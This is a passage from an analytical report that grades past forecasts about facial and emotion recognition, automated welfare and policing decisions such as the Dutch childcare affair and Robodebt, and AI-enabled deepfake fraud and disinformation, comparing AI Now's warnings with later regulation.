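Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with other faces stored the same way. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one stored picture. Police mostly use the software for a harder task, searching thousands or millions of faces for the closest matches to a photograph. The search returns a ranked list, which may not include the right person. Affect recognition rests on a bolder claim, that software can tell from the same images what people feel or what they are like. None of Benaich's 69 forecasts concerns either technology, but both were near the top of AI Now's recommendations in 2018 and 2019.

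### What AI Now asked for

AI Now's first warning, in October 2017, concerned police body cameras. Campolo and colleagues noted that Axon, the maker of the Taser, was offering free cameras to every US police department and had set up an AI division to analyse the footage. They warned that such software could reproduce racial bias while appearing objective. They also endorsed a comparison of programs that predict criminality from facial photographs to physiognomy, the discredited doctrine that a face reveals character.

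In December 2018, Whittaker and colleagues recommended national laws on facial and emotion recognition, with strong oversight and clear limits. They argued that posting a notice was not enough and that communities should have the right to reject these technologies in public and private settings. They singled out emotion recognition in hiring, insurance, education and policing. One of their examples was the University of St Thomas in Minnesota, which had looked at using a webcam and Microsoft's software to show teachers how a class was feeling.

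The AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report*, published that December, went further. Its first recommendation was a ban on affect recognition in important decisions, such as hiring, pricing insurance, assessing patients' pain and judging pupils' performance. The second was a halt to facial recognition in surveillance, policing, education and employment until researchers had studied the risks and lawmakers had written adequate rules. The eighth asked states to copy the Biometric Information Privacy Act, a 2008 Illinois law that lets people sue companies for collecting their face or fingerprint data without consent, and to widen it to cover governments too.

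These recommendations rest on three factual premises: facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, it does harm even when it works, and affect recognition does not measure what its sellers claim.

### The scientific objection to reading emotions

Whittaker and colleagues traced commercial affect recognition to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that everyone shares a few basic emotions, such as anger, fear and happiness, and shows them on the face in the same way. If he was right, a program only has to learn which muscle movements go with which emotion. AI Now relied on his critics, above all the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. In July 2019 Barrett and four colleagues published a review that asked whether an emotion usually produces the same expression, whether that expression occurs only with that emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures.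 The evidence was weak on all three. Adults scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating. A program that equates scowling with anger would miss most anger and mistake some concentration for anger.

Later experiments support the review. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors portraying detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise produced a moderately reliable and specific expression, and viewers judged the same face differently once they knew the scenario. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little sign of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. Barrett co-wrote both studies, so they do not independently confirm her review.

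The best evidence for emotion recognition comes from people with a commercial interest in it. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study of 45,231 videos of people reacting in North America, Europe and Japan, found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one emotional experience from another. Alan Cowen, who led the study, founded the emotion-AI company Hume AI. The finding suggests that faces carry more information about feeling than the harshest critics allow. But a pattern across tens of thousands of videos doesn't show what one candidate feels in a job interview, or whether that candidate would do the job well. AI Now's objection to using the software for important decisions about individuals, in hiring, insurance, education and policing, still holds. AI Now did overstate its case in 2018, when its report's summary called the field "debunked pseudoscience"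 while the body described the field's foundations as controversial among psychologists.

### City bans and company pauses

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to one on 14 May 2019 to stop city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, the first such ban in the United States. In a talk that October, published as the AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019), Crawford and Whittaker credited a campaign led by groups like Media Justice. Somerville and Oakland had passed bans by then, and more than a dozen other places did so over the next two years. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public.

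Within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general-purpose facial recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to US police until there was a national law. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely. In 2018, AI Now had joined the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and more than 30 other groups in asking Amazon to stop selling the software to governments. Amazon refused for two years, despite protests by its own employees, so the street protests probably mattered more than any report. The pauses left specialist suppliers free to sell, including Clearview AI, which had built its database by copying billions of photographs from websites and social media.

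### Wrong matches and wrongful arrests

Whittaker and colleagues based their claim about racial bias partly on an ACLU test that used Amazon's Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. The AI Now report mistakenly gave error rates of nearly 40% for non-white members and 5% for white ones. Members of colour held about a fifth of the seats and accounted for nearly 40% of the wrong matches, but their error rate was closer to 10%, compared with about 4% for white members. Amazon also objected that the ACLU had used the software's default setting, which accepts weaker matches than the company advised for police work.

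In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found racial bias in many of the 189 facial recognition algorithms it tested. In one-to-one comparisons, these algorithms produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. The best algorithms showed much smaller gaps.

A wrong facial recognition match can lead to a wrongful arrest when police treat it as an identification. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. The software had matched an old driving licence photograph of him to a blurry security video. Detectives then put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video. Any close lookalike would probably have passed that check. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed to stop making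 arrests based only on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

The *Washington Post* counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by January 2025. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that the ACLU filed two more lawsuits over such arrests that year, in Maryland and Florida. These numbers are tiny compared with the number of searches, but they are minimums because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software.

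Errors have since become rarer. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, leading to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate, and the force was assessing itself, but the figures suggest that AI Now's objections based on error have weakened as the software has improved. Crawford and Whittaker had already argued in 2019 that even perfectly accurate facial recognition would do unequal harm, because police watch poor and non-white people more closely.

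### Repeals and growth

Several of the early restrictions did not last. Virginia's legislature largely banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and allowed it again in 2022. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 and permitted it for violent crimes in July 2022, after a rise in shootings. California's three-year moratorium on its use with police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. AI Now had wanted communities to make the final decision on whether to allow the technology, and in New Orleans the elected council chose to bring it back.

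Some police forces got around the bans that survived. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run searches for them. It found in 2025 that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network, although the city's 2022 ordinance did not allow such continuous scanning. Facial recognition on police body cameras, AI Now's oldest example, has also returned. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, conceded in 2018 that the technology was not accurate enough for operational decisions, and a year later the company agreed not to put it on body cameras. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare passing faces with a watch list.

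The biggest change came in US immigration enforcement. In 2025 immigration agents started using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets them photograph people in the street and search government databases for their identity and immigration status. The app can harm people even when it identifies them correctly, since a match can lead straight to detention. Crawford had written in 2019 that such systems are "dangerous when they fail, and harmful when they work". In 2017 Campolo and colleagues had also described immigration agents' growing access to biometric data.

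Opposition continues too. *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reports that Milwaukee's police no longer use facial recognition, but cases that involved it are still in the courts. In New York the dispute has moved to private companies. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) describes face and voice scans in the city's businesses and homes, and new bills to restrict them. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has endorsed a ban in places open to the public, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a campaign group.

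Members of Congress first proposed a federal moratorium on biometric surveillance in June 2020 and did so again on 25 September 2026. None of the earlier versions passed. The latest bill would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and make some grants to states depend on matching bans. According to *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026), agencies would also need explicit permission from Congress to use such systems.

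The Illinois model of private lawsuits has not spread far either. Most states that have since regulated biometric data leave enforcement to the attorney general, and Illinois cut the damages available under its own law in 2024. Enforcement by an attorney general can also be effective, though. Texas obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 under a law that only its attorney general can enforce.

### Europe's limits on police

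The European Union's AI Act came closest to the national law that AI Now had requested. Since 2 February 2025 it has barred police from identifying people by live camera in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. For these uses, police need a national law that permits them and approval from a court or independent authority. In an emergency, they may request approval up to 24 hours afterwards. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its own. Another clause forbids sorting people by their biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation. Whittaker and colleagues had discussed a Stanford study that claimed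 to detect sexuality from photographs.

However, the Act does not ban searches of recorded footage, the method that led to Williams's arrest. It classes them as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. An early test of the ban on live facial recognition came in March 2025, when Hungary let its police use the technology to identify people at banned Pride marches. Digital rights groups argued that this broke the Act.

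### The European ban on reading emotions

Affect recognition met almost no political opposition at first. Quartz's *Amazon and Microsoft claim AI can read human emotions* described it in 2018 as a product that large companies were already promoting. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Issue Urgent Warning Against Facial Scanning* (2018), Crawford told The Intercept that the industry was making "some very suspect claims", citing Faception, which claimed to spot terrorists from their faces, and HireVue, which scored job applicants on video. According to Inavate's *NYU report calls for strict curbs on AI emotion-detection software*, the institute made affect recognition its top priority a year later because it believed there was still time to stop wide adoption.

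Two of the companies cut back facial analysis before any law required it. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces because doing so added little to the analysis of their words. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would withdraw the features that inferred emotions from faces, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, left emotion recognition legal and mostly required companies to tell people about it. Two months later, the EU's data protection authorities asked for a ban. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to prohibit it in workplaces, education, policing and border control. Governments resisted the bans in policing and border control, and the final law bans software that infers emotions from biometric data only at work and in education. That ban also took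 effect on 2 February 2025.

Employers and schools may still use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, detecting tiredness in a pilot does not count as emotion recognition, because tiredness, like pain, is a physical state. The ban does not cover software that analyses written text, because text is not biometric data. A call centre may track its customers' emotions but not its employees'. Police and border guards may use the technology under the rules for high-risk systems. The ban covers two of the four uses that AI Now named in 2018, education and hiring, since the guidelines treat job applicants as part of the workplace. It does not cover the other two, insurance and policing.

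The preamble to the EU AI Act gives the same scientific reason as AI Now, citing "limited reliability", "lack of specificity" and "limited generalisability". Barrett and colleagues had listed the same three failings, so the wording is better evidence of their influence than of AI Now's. AI Now publicised the argument early, but the amendments came from European regulators, members of parliament and campaigners.

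### What the other series published

The AI Index and the State of AI Report both covered the dispute over facial recognition after it was already in the news. The 2019 AI Index, published seven months after San Francisco voted to ban the technology, listed it among the main subjects of news coverage about AI ethics, and the 2021 edition charted how accurate the software had become. The State of AI Report covered wrongful arrests from facial recognition in October 2020, more than a year after the ban. The AI100 panel of 2016 was more optimistic. It suggested that software analysing video, speech and gait might help interviewers and security guards detect possible deception, and it warned about bias in security screening only in general terms.

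Analysts wrote about emotion recognition mainly as a market. Gartner said in January 2018 that by 2022 personal devices would know more about people's emotional state than their own families did. In October 2019 it forecast that AI identification of emotions would influence more than half of the online advertisements people see by 2024. Nothing suggests that this came close to happening. Biometric Update's *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition* reported the institute's warning alongside a forecast that "affective computing" would grow from $22.2 billion in 2019 to $90 billion in 2024. That category covers much more than facial analysis, so nobody can check the forecast against one product. But Affectiva, one of the best-known companies in the field, sold for $73.5 million in 2021.

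### A dispute already under way

Much of what AI Now published on facial recognition was already public knowledge. Researchers at Georgetown University had shown in October 2016 that about half of American adults were in face databases that police could search. The 2018 report cites academics and an ACLU official who had already called for bans, members of Congress who were questioning Amazon, and Microsoft's president, who wanted regulation. San Francisco's ordinance was introduced in January 2019, weeks after the report came out. AI Now had not yet asked for a ban, and by the time it called for a moratorium in December 2019, at least four cities had passed bans.

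The objection that AI Now predicted nothing is therefore mostly right about the San Francisco ban. Its 2017 passage on body cameras came 19 months before the vote, but was more about predicting suspicious behaviour than identifying faces. Its specific warning came only five months before the vote, too late to count as foresight. AI Now was more original about what would happen next. In 2019 it wrote that government adoption was outpacing regulation, when most of the news was about new bans, and events since 2022 have supported that claim.

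The AI Now Report 2018 warned about affect recognition before the legal fight over it began, though psychologists had argued about Paul Ekman's theories of facial expression for decades. The report identified the technology's weak scientific basis and said it would cause trouble in workplaces and classrooms. More than two years later, the European Commission published a draft AI Act that would still have allowed it in both.

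AI Now had more success in getting rules against affect recognition than against facial recognition, though the harms of facial recognition are better documented. It described those harms well, apart from the inflated error rates, but got short-lived city bans and no national US law. Two of the uses of affect recognition it opposed are now illegal across the EU, yet there is much less evidence that the technology harmed people on a large scale, and no equivalent of the Detroit arrest. The danger may have been smaller than AI Now believed, or early criticism may have helped to stop the technology before it spread. The retreats by HireVue and Microsoft fit both explanations. Applicants who lose a job because of a bad emotion score rarely find out, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that there was no harm.

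| Report | First specific mention | Lead time | Grade | Fate of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now: facial recognition | December 2018 | 5 months before San Francisco's ban | Partly foresaw | City bans, some reversed; no national US law; EU limits on live police use from 2025 |
| AI Now: affect recognition | December 2018 | 6 years 2 months before the EU ban applied | Foresaw | Banned in EU workplaces and education, with exceptions; legal elsewhere under conditions |
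| State of AI Report | No forecast on either; wrongful arrests covered in October 2020 | None | Silent | None made |
| AI Index | Facial recognition as a news topic, December 2019 | None | Silent | None made |
| AI100 (2016 panel) | Detection of deception, presented as a benefit | None | Silent | None made |
| Gartner | Emotion recognition as a market, January 2018 | None | Silent on facial recognition; wrong on affect recognition | None made |
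| Forrester | None among the predictions it has reviewed | None | Silent | None made |

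## Automated decisions in welfare, policing and hiring

Much of the software officials use to judge people works from records about them rather than images of their faces. An automated decision system may set the hours of home care a disabled person receives, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, or select benefit claims for fraud investigation. Some of these systems learn patterns from past cases, and others apply a formula written by a civil servant. AI Now's criticism covers both kinds, because Campolo and colleagues counted even early rule-based programs as AI.

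### The call to stop using black boxes

The first recommendation in AI Now's October 2017 report was that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education, should stop using "black box" systems. People can see what such a system decides but can't examine how. The recommendation covered both software from outside vendors and programs that agencies had written themselves. Campolo and colleagues were concerned about due process, since a decision that nobody can explain is very hard to contest. At a minimum, they wanted agencies to open their systems to public auditing, testing and review.

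In December 2018, Whittaker and colleagues also called on vendors to waive trade secrecy and any other legal claim that would prevent a full audit of software sold to governments. One of their examples was Houston, where the school district used a private company's scores in deciding which teachers to promote or dismiss. No district employee could explain or reproduce the scores, and when the teachers sued, the company fought to keep its method secret. The district settled and gave up the software. Whittaker and colleagues also asked governments to expand the powers of agencies that already oversee a single field, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, arguing that a national AI safety body would lack the expertise to regulate welfare, schools and hospitals.

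Whittaker and colleagues' clearest welfare case came from Arkansas. After a nurse's assessment, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of home care per week. In 2016 the state's assessor used a new algorithm that cut her care to 32 hours, with no explanation and no chance to object. Hundreds of other people lost hours in the same way, until a legal aid group sued the state and won. Whittaker and colleagues pointed out that one flawed program can harm everyone in the scheme, not only the people a single biased assessor sees. They also warned that agencies under pressure to cut costs tend to judge these programs by how much they save.

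### How an impact assessment is meant to work

AI Now also proposed a procedure for deciding whether an agency should use a particular system. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) modelled it on the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies write before major projects.

The process starts before an agency buys a system or accepts one as a gift. The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system so the public can check whether it leaves out anything important. It then discloses every system it has or plans to have, with the purpose, reach and timetable of each. It assesses each system for errors, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it will deal with them. It also explains how outside researchers will get access once the system is running. The public comments before the agency makes its final decision.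 Anyone who thinks the agency has hidden a system or overlooked a serious problem can complain to an oversight body and, if that fails, go to court. The agency repeats the process regularly, for example every two years.

The definition determines which software an agency must assess. If it is too broad, agencies have to assess spell-checkers, and if it is too narrow, they need not assess the software that allocates school places. Reisman and colleagues included donated software because of cases like New Orleans, where the data analysis company Palantir gave the police its software for free, which made the deal less visible to the city council. The mayor's office let the contract expire in 2018, after a journalist revealed it.

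Agencies assess themselves, which is an obvious weakness. Reisman and colleagues conceded that the assessment could become a formality, so they wanted the public to be able to challenge it. Governments that adopted the idea have mostly left out public challenges. Canada requires its federal agencies to complete a checklist version, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*. The answers produce a score that determines which safeguards apply, but the public has no comment period and no special right to stop a system. In the United States, members of Congress proposed a similar duty for large companies in the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, but it has never passed.

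### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for the poorest families, and reclaims any excess later. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it adopted a "risk classification model" in 2013 to find incorrect applications. The model's developers had built it by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. It scored each new application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It suspended payments to the highest-scoring applicants and sent their cases to a civil servant, who could not see why the score was high.

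Officials could reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature. If a parent they had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them repay in instalments. Poorer families often owed more because they had received more. The authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, so it had a reason to reclaim money whether or not the accusation was right. By June 2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

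A parliamentary committee published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, on 17 December 2020. Five days later the responsible ministers sent a letter to the lower house of parliament. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020) described violations of the basic principles of the rule of law and noted that the committee blamed lawmakers and the courts as well as the tax authority. The reference event for this case is the resignation of the whole cabinet on 15 January 2021.

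It is hard to say how much of the harm the model caused. In a case that helped to expose the affair, the tax authority stopped the benefits of about 232 families in September 2014, as it later acknowledged (Belastingdienst, 2017). All were clients of one childminding agency that officials had singled out in a fraud investigation, so they did not need a score to find the families. Officials also searched by nationality themselves, investigating all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. It influenced which families officials investigated, but the harsh rules caused most of the damage afterwards.

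AI Now's 2017 recommendation against black-box systems fits the affair better than its 2018 call for vendors to waive trade secrecy. The model was a black box to both parents and officials, but the tax authority ran it itself, so a vendor's waiver would not have helped. Amnesty International found that the authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model. An impact assessment might have helped, mainly by letting outsiders see the model. An authority that saw nothing wrong with scoring people by citizenship might well have approved the model, but independent researchers would probably have objected.

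In February 2020, while the affair was still unfolding, a Dutch court accepted part of AI Now's argument. It stopped SyRI, a separate system that combined government data to predict welfare fraud, partly because the state would not reveal enough about how the system worked. But Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) quotes the Dutch privacy regulator as finding that "very little has changed" inside government since the parliamentary inquiry.

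### Robodebt

Australia's scandal involved much simpler software. From 2016 the welfare agency, Centrelink, compared the income that people had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. Where the two did not match and the person could not supply better evidence, the program spread the annual income evenly over the year:

assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Averaging annual income across fortnights is accurate only for people with steady earnings. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, so the program assumed they earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had truthfully reported no income. Centrelink then demanded repayment, and the person had to find old payslips to prove the agency wrong.

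In November 2019, the government conceded in a court case that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In July 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law.

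Robodebt supports AI Now's warning about cost-cutting, because the government introduced it to save money. But it is a poor example of a black box, because journalists had explained the formula by January 2017. The government kept using it for almost three more years. Recipients understood well enough what Centrelink had done, but the agency made them responsible for disproving the debt. Opening the system to audit would not have solved that problem unless someone had the power to stop the scheme.

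### What was already public

Both scandals were already public when AI Now published its report in October 2017. Robodebt had been national news in Australia for nine months, and both the Commonwealth Ombudsman and a Senate committee had reported on it. In the United States, a review had found that Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud was wrong in 93% of about 22,000 cases. The legal scholar Danielle Citron had written about due process in automated government decisions almost a decade earlier. AI Now's *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies*, a post announcing the 2017 report, presents the recommendation as a response to known cases, including software that predicted reoffending and the Texas teachers' lawsuit.

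In the Netherlands, the treatment of the families became public before the model's role did. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), a report for the National Ombudsman published two months before AI Now's report, described the approach to the 232 families as disproportionately harsh. Four official bodies had also warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly put people into serious debt. Details of how the model used citizenship became public only in July 2020, when the data protection authority reported on it.

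AI Now added the general claim that agencies would adopt such systems faster than people gained any means of contesting them, and that welfare offices were among the places where this would do most damage. It did not discover the harm, and the section on government decisions in its 2018 report names neither country, but the Dutch affair fits the claim closely. On the definitions used here, AI Now's grade is "foresaw", with a lead time of three years and three months. The lead time would still be two years and one month if counted from December 2018, when the Arkansas case and the warning about cost-cutting were published.

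### Policing and hiring

AI Now objected that predictive policing software trained on police records sends officers back to the places they already patrol. Campolo and colleagues cited a study which found that PredPol, a widely used program, would have increased policing in Oakland's neighbourhoods of colour. Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in April 2020, and Santa Cruz, an early customer, banned predictive policing two months later. In 2023 the news site The Markup checked about 23,600 of the program's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1% matched a reported crime. Since February 2025 the EU has banned software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, but police may still use software that predicts where crimes will happen.

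In hiring, AI Now's 2017 report called for more research and policy, and a year later Whittaker and colleagues described how an experimental Amazon tool had marked down graduates of two women's colleges. New York City passed the first major law. In 2017 its council considered a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of their algorithms, but it settled for a task force. Whittaker was a member, and several members complained that the city would not tell them which systems it used. In 2021 the council passed Local Law 144, which applies to private employers and has been enforced since July 2023. Employers who rely heavily on automated hiring tools must tell applicants they use them, commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary of the results.

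The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum, so an employer with a very low ratio only has to publish it.

Few employers seem to have published audits. Researchers who checked 391 employers within months of the law taking effect found audits from 18. Some of the others may not have used tools the law covers, but outsiders can't tell because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. A state audit in December 2025 faulted the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while state auditors found 17 at the same companies.

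Colorado passed a much broader law in May 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by software used in hiring, lending, housing, insurance, health care and government services, and to assess each system's impact every year. Technology companies objected, and Governor Jared Polis signed it despite doubts. The legislature first postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, as the Trump administration pressed states to abandon such laws, it replaced the law before the main duties had applied. The new version, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, but companies must still tell people about the software, explain adverse decisions and offer a human review.

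### Europe's delayed rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to what AI Now had wanted for public agencies. Its high-risk category includes software that helps decide on benefits, sort job applicants or assess a person's risk of offending. Suppliers must test these systems for errors and bias, document them, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Public authorities using them must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, and people affected by a decision can demand an explanation. Unlike AI Now's procedure, the Act gives the public no comment period and outside researchers no general right of access. It also covers almost every field in a single law, an approach Whittaker and colleagues had argued against, though existing sector regulators enforce parts of it.

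The Act would have treated the two scandals differently. The Dutch model learned from past cases and scored people for benefits, so it would probably have counted as high-risk. If Australia had run Robodebt in Europe, it would probably have fallen outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only apply rules written by people. Other laws would still have applied.

None of the Act's high-risk duties has taken effect yet. Most were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, policing and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act had also given public authorities until August 2030 to bring many of their existing systems, such as old fraud models, into line.

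Benaich's team had forecast something like this in the October 2024 State of AI Report, predicting that early implementation of the Act would be softer than anticipated "after lawmakers worry they've overreached". A year later the team graded the prediction partly correct, because the European Commission was phasing in the obligations and relying first on a voluntary code for general-purpose models. That was weak evidence, since the Act itself had set out the phases and provided for the code. The first bans had also taken effect on schedule, and in July 2025 the Commission had publicly ruled out a pause. Given what had happened by October 2025, it would have been fairer to grade the prediction as wrong.

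The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, about six weeks after the team had graded the forecast, and the law changed the following July. Under the team's rule, a forecast that comes true late is still a miss, but this one gave good early notice, coming 13 months before the proposal and 21 months before the amendment took effect. Its stated reason was only partly right. The Commission mainly argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, although worries that regulation was hurting European industry clearly mattered too. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images, so it did not soften every part of the Act.

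### What the other series published

The remaining series contained little about public agencies before the Dutch government fell. The 2016 AI100 panel was fairly hopeful about predictive policing. It suggested that well-designed tools might reduce human bias, but also worried about excessive surveillance. The first AI Index, in 2017, concentrated on research papers, investment and test scores, and listed social risks among the subjects it did not yet measure.

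Gartner came closest to foreseeing these harms. In February 2018 it forecast that 85% of AI projects through 2022 would produce erroneous results because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams managing them. Nobody could check the figure, and Gartner addressed it to executives whose projects might fail rather than to people who might lose their benefits.

| Report | First specific mention | Lead time | Grade | Fate of recommendation |
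|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | October 2017 | 3 years 3 months | Foresaw | No general end to black boxes; checklist assessments in Canada; EU high-risk duties delayed to December 2027; narrow hiring law in New York City; Colorado's law cut back before it applied |
| State of AI Report | October 2024, on the EU Act only | None | Silent | None made |
| AI Index | None before January 2021 | None | Silent | None made |
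| AI100 (2016 panel) | Predictive policing, mostly as a benefit; nothing on welfare | None | Silent | None made |
| Gartner | Biased AI projects in general, February 2018 | None | Silent | None made |
| Forrester | None among the predictions it has reviewed | None | Silent | None made |

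## Deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks

It is much harder for people to sue an anonymous fraudster, a foreign propagandist or a stranger who turns their photograph into pornography than to sue a welfare agency over its software. AI Now's recommendations from 2017 to 2019 were about companies and governments, and none dealt with people like these. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a one-off report by 26 authors, gave the most thorough early account of deliberate misuse.

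### A five-year list of threats

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report, was written by people from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. One of them was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The report covers only deliberate misuse, and only technology that had at least been demonstrated or was plausible within five years, meaning by early 2023. It divides the threats into digital security (hacking and online fraud), physical security (attacks with drones and robots) and political security (surveillance, propaganda and fabricated evidence).

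They argued mainly that AI would let fraudsters send personal messages to many people at once. A fraudster who sends the same email to a million people puts little effort into each and rarely succeeds, while one who studies a victim and writes a personal message succeeds more often but spends hours on it. AI could do the studying and writing instead. In a later experiment that supports this argument, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent test emails to 101 volunteers, and 54% clicked the link in messages that AI had researched and written by itself. The click rate was the same for messages from human experts and 12% for generic ones.

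The report lists nineteen scenarios, which the authors said were not "definitive forecasts". A scenario that never happened is therefore not a failed prediction, but it's still possible to check which came true in the five years. Three scenarios, one from each area, had quite different results.

The digital impersonation scenario in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had chatbots winning people's trust in long conversations and perhaps eventually posing as another person in a video chat. In 2019 thieves imitated a chief executive's voice and obtained €220,000 from a British energy company. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants were fakes. The voice fraud fell well within the paper's five-year forecast period and the video fraud came about a year after it, so this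 scenario is a hit.

In the physical scenario, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb recognises a finance minister's face and kills her. This forecast was a miss, as nothing like it had happened by 2023. Drones carrying explosives exploded near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in August 2018, but people flew them. Brundage and colleagues had pointed out that the danger from cheap drones did not depend on AI.

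The political scenario involved realistic fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks. In March 2022, hackers broke into a Ukrainian news site and posted a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling his soldiers to surrender. The forecast counts as partly correct because the fake appeared on time, but it was crude, Zelenskyy denied it the same day, and the soldiers fought on.

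### The election alarm

By 2024, most of the public worry about deepfakes was about elections. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk for the next two years. The Forum had asked 1,490 experts to rate the severity of 34 risks from 1 to 7, and this one had the highest average, 4.7. In a separate question, 53% named AI-generated misinformation among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, second only to extreme weather at 66%. The Forum noted that close to three billion people would be voting within two years and warned that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies".

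The ranking shows how bad the experts thought false information could be, whatever its source, but not how likely they thought it was. It also doesn't measure fear of AI, since the same experts ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 29th over the same two years. Business leaders were less worried about misinformation in their own countries than the headline suggests, ranking it first in India but sixth in the United States and eleventh in the United Kingdom.

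Gartner had been much more definite, forecasting in October 2017 that by 2022 most people in rich countries would consume more false information than true. This was badly wrong, at least for the United States. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen and colleagues, 2020) estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet.

The State of AI Report graded as partly correct its 2023 forecast that a generative AI media company would face an investigation over the 2024 US campaign. The closest event was in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. Officials pursued him and the phone companies that carried the calls, but not the company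 whose software cloned the voice. Because the forecast was about a generative AI company, these calls do not justify the partly correct grade.

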